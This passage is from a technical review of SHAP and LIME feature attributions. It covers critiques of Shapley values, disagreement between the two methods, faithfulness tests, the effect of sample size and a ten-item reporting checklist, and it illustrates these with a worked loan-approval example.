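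For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly. At 20 evaluations per feature, a model with 30 features needs 600 evaluations, compared with 210,800 for KernelSHAP's default setting with 100 background rows. Another option is to change the Shapley calculation. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that SHAP divides up the model's output, while a counterfactual explanation shows which features to change to get a different prediction. The paper modifies both approaches so that they are equivalent.

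### Credit for irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a different objection with a small logical example, which can be restated as a lending rule. A bank approves existing customers if they have a clean repayment record, and new customers if they have a guarantor. It rejects an existing customer who has a bad record and a guarantor. Having a guarantor makes no difference for existing customers, yet its Shapley value in this case is +12.5 percentage points.

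| Already known about the applicant | Approval rate | With a guarantor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 75% | 1/3 |
| existing customer | 50% | 50% | 1/6 |
| bad record | 25% | 50% | 1/6 |
| existing customer, bad record | 0% | 0% | 1/3 |

The example assumes that features are yes/no and that all eight combinations are equally likely. It also uses Huang and Marques-Silva's strict definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant only if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other values are. Here the only such set consists of being an existing customer and having a bad record.

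A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. If the same customer had a clean record, the bank would approve the loan, and one minimal set of facts that guarantees approval would be that the customer is an existing one and has a clean record. But the Shapley value of being an existing customer is zero because its effects cancel out. Knowing it raises the approval rate from 75% to 100% if only the clean record is known, and lowers it from 75% to 50% if only the guarantor is known.

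Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example where both errors occur. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1.5 or −0.5, depending on feature 2. When both features are 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and feature 2's is 0.25. They also construct a continuous model with the same problem, so the flaw isn't limited to yes/no decisions.

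These examples don't violate the dummy condition. The guarantor changes $v$ for two of the four subsets in the table, so the Shapley value must give it some credit. One could argue that the 12.5 points correctly describe what a guarantor is worth when other facts about the applicant may be missing. The bank could also use only existing customers as the background, which would give the guarantor exactly zero.

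Other replies are less convincing. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend Shapley attributions that use marginal replacement. Their defence answers objections based on correlated features, but it doesn't help with the lending example, where the features are independent and marginal and conditional replacement give the same result. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and its role in scientific discoveries, and reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

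It is also unclear how often the problem matters in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges the objection that the example classifiers are too simple. It reports that the problem affects a larger share of Boolean classifiers than earlier work had found, but that share may not hold for trained models, which are not a random sample of logical formulas.

The critics blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They replace the value function with one where $v(S)$ is 1 if the values in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the rejected customer, customer status and repayment record then get 1/2 each and the guarantor gets 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how to assign responsibility for database query results, also suggests measures based on minimal sets to remedy SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

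Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from their program, nuSHAP, with those from SHAP on 11 data sets, using a score that is 1 when two rankings have the same leading features. The average score ranged from 0.00 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on Iris. But when nuSHAP works from a sample of inputs, it treats a set of values as sufficient if no sampled input with those values gets a different prediction. If no other applicant in the sample has the same income, that income alone would count as sufficient, even if the model ignored income.

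The dispute is largely about what a zero attribution should mean. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several kinds of irrelevance in *Null importance*. A model may ignore a feature everywhere, or only near one input. A feature may also be statistically unrelated to the outcome, useless for predicting it, or without causal effect on it. The guarantor feature has no effect for this customer, but the model uses it for others.

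### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a user can infer from attributions. It doesn't imply that two methods must differ, although Sarpong and Commey say it makes such disagreement unavoidable.

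Two methods can disagree because of sampling error or because they estimate different quantities. Suppose LIME keeps each feature in the loan example with probability 1/4 and weights all masks equally. Income's attribution then converges to 27.5, while its Shapley value is 35. With enough masks for bias to be negligible, independent runs of LIME and KernelSHAP have an average squared difference of about

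$$(27.5 - 35)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\text{LIME}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{SHAP}).$$

With 100 masks each, the variances are about 3.9 and 3.8, so sampling causes 12% of the squared difference. With 1,000 masks each, it causes about 1%. Repeating each method with several seeds gives estimates of the two variances, and subtracting both from the squared difference leaves the part that comes from different targets.

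*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses this kind of control to study how grouping numerical values into ranges affects LIME and SHAP. It measures the variation between seeds and treats it as a noise floor for judging other differences. But if all the seeds share the same 40 background rows, the noise floor doesn't include the error from choosing those rows.

When LIME and SHAP disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output, such as a probability or its log-odds, and use the same features. They then recommend comparing the value functions and reference inputs, and after that measuring each method's sampling error against a run with a larger budget. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks counts as substantive. With their default settings for tables, the two methods already differ in what they explain, because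 LIME explains a range of incomes and SHAP explains the exact income.

### Tests of faithfulness

A faithfulness test checks whether attributions match the model's behaviour. The deletion test removes features from the full input, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. The insertion test adds them to an empty input in the same order. Each test's score is the average output across the steps, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

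| Order | Outputs under deletion | Score | Outputs under insertion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, age | 70, 20, 10, 10 | 23.3 | 10, 30, 70, 70 | 46.7 |
| savings, income, age | 70, 30, 10, 10 | 26.7 | 10, 20, 70, 70 | 43.3 |
| age, savings, income | 70, 70, 30, 10 | 46.7 | 10, 10, 20, 70 | 23.3 |

The scores correctly favour ranking income first. But they depend only on the order of the attributions, so 35, 25 and 0 score the same as 50, 40 and 0. A good score is therefore evidence that the ranking is right, but not that the sizes of the attributions are.

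The replacement rule also affects the score. With the average-brightness model from the section on LIME, mean-colour filling gives a flat curve for every ranking. Filling with black makes the curve fall fastest when the brightest patches are replaced first.

Infidelity, another measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, does take the sizes into account. For a randomly chosen set $R$ of removed features, it compares the drop that the attributions predict with the actual drop:

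$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N\setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In the loan example, the best attributions depend on how many features the test removes:

| Attributions | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, two removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 35, 25, 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Drops from removing one feature: 50, 40, 0 | 0 | 300 |

The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues shows the same effect on real data. One of their tests correlates attributions with the changes in output when features are replaced. For inputs that all the models classified correctly, mean scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. They suggest that ablation scored so well because it perturbs features much as the test does. A test that removed features cumulatively, in order of importance, barely separated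 the methods, with means of 0.517, 0.527 and 0.523 for models with F1 scores of 60–65%.

The data and model can matter more than the choice of method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used sets of similarly accurate models to measure how closely the ranking of features by attribution matched their ranking by the model's sensitivity to them. Random attributions would give a rank correlation of about zero. On California Housing, the correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On Wine Quality, which has eleven correlated features, it was only 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME.

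Removing features can also lower the output because the altered inputs look unnatural. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) therefore deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model and compares its drop in accuracy with the drop after random deletions. But the new model may learn to use a duplicate of a deleted feature. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the original model relied entirely on the deleted one.

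Testing explanations on a model with known behaviour is a more direct check. For text, researchers can plant a word that predicts the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether the explanation ranks it near the top. This shows whether a method can find that kind of shortcut, but real models may rely on subtler patterns. Researchers can also measure sampling error precisely on models whose Shapley values can be computed exactly, such as tree ensembles, but this doesn't show whether the Shapley value answers the user's question.

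Some models are built to defeat these methods. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. More masks would only add more inputs on which the model does not discriminate. A deletion test that produced the same kind of inputs could also miss the discrimination.

### Does faithfulness keep improving with more samples?

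The loan example suggests that it improves up to a limit. With each feature kept half the time, LIME's surrogate has an average squared error on new masks of about

$$56.25\left(1 + \frac{4}{m}\right).$$

The 4 is the number of fitted coefficients, including the intercept. The error is 58.5 with 100 masks and 56.5 with 1,000, and adding more masks cannot bring it below 56.25. Results on tests that depend only on the ranking stop improving once the ranking is stable.

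*ExpProof* (2025) increased LIME's sample size from 300 to 5,000 when explaining neural networks. Fidelity rose on every data set, but its variation shrank significantly only on German Credit. Because the comparison covers only two sample sizes, it can't show where the improvement levels off.

*Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (2024) tested more sample sizes on three-dimensional shapes divided into 32 parts. The explanations varied below 750 samples and stayed the same above, but the weighted $R^2$, a measure of fit, generally fell as the sample grew. When there are few samples, fit on the samples used for the regression is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a regression can partly fit noise. With 32 coefficients, it can reach an ordinary $R^2$ of about 0.32 on 100 outputs of pure noise, but only about 0.04 on 750.

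*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which tested the largest range of sample sizes, compared LIME with two methods that impose a constraint LIME's surrogate violates. On all four benchmarks, both methods had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. The paper attributes LIME's remaining error to the violated constraint, which more samples can't fix. Both the methods and the error measure come from this paper, so other measures might show a smaller gap.

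### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what authors should disclose when they publish attributions. The right-hand column applies the checklist to a KernelSHAP explanation of a loan decision.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and explained output | the network, its training data, and whether the output is a probability or log-odds |
| 2. Features and display | occupation as one feature; signed values, with none hidden |
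| 3. Reference data | 100 random training rows |
| 4. Value function | marginal replacement |
| 5. Sampling design | paired masks, drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities |
| 6. Axioms | which conditions the method satisfies with this value function |
| 7. Approximation | number of masks, seeds and standard errors |
| 8. Sanity check | whether attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised |
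| 9. Evaluation | at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10. Known failure modes | correlated features, unnatural inputs |

Only the fifth and seventh items deal with sampling. For the eighth, authors who use KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME may have to run the randomisation check themselves, because the survey's table of published checks has no results for these methods.
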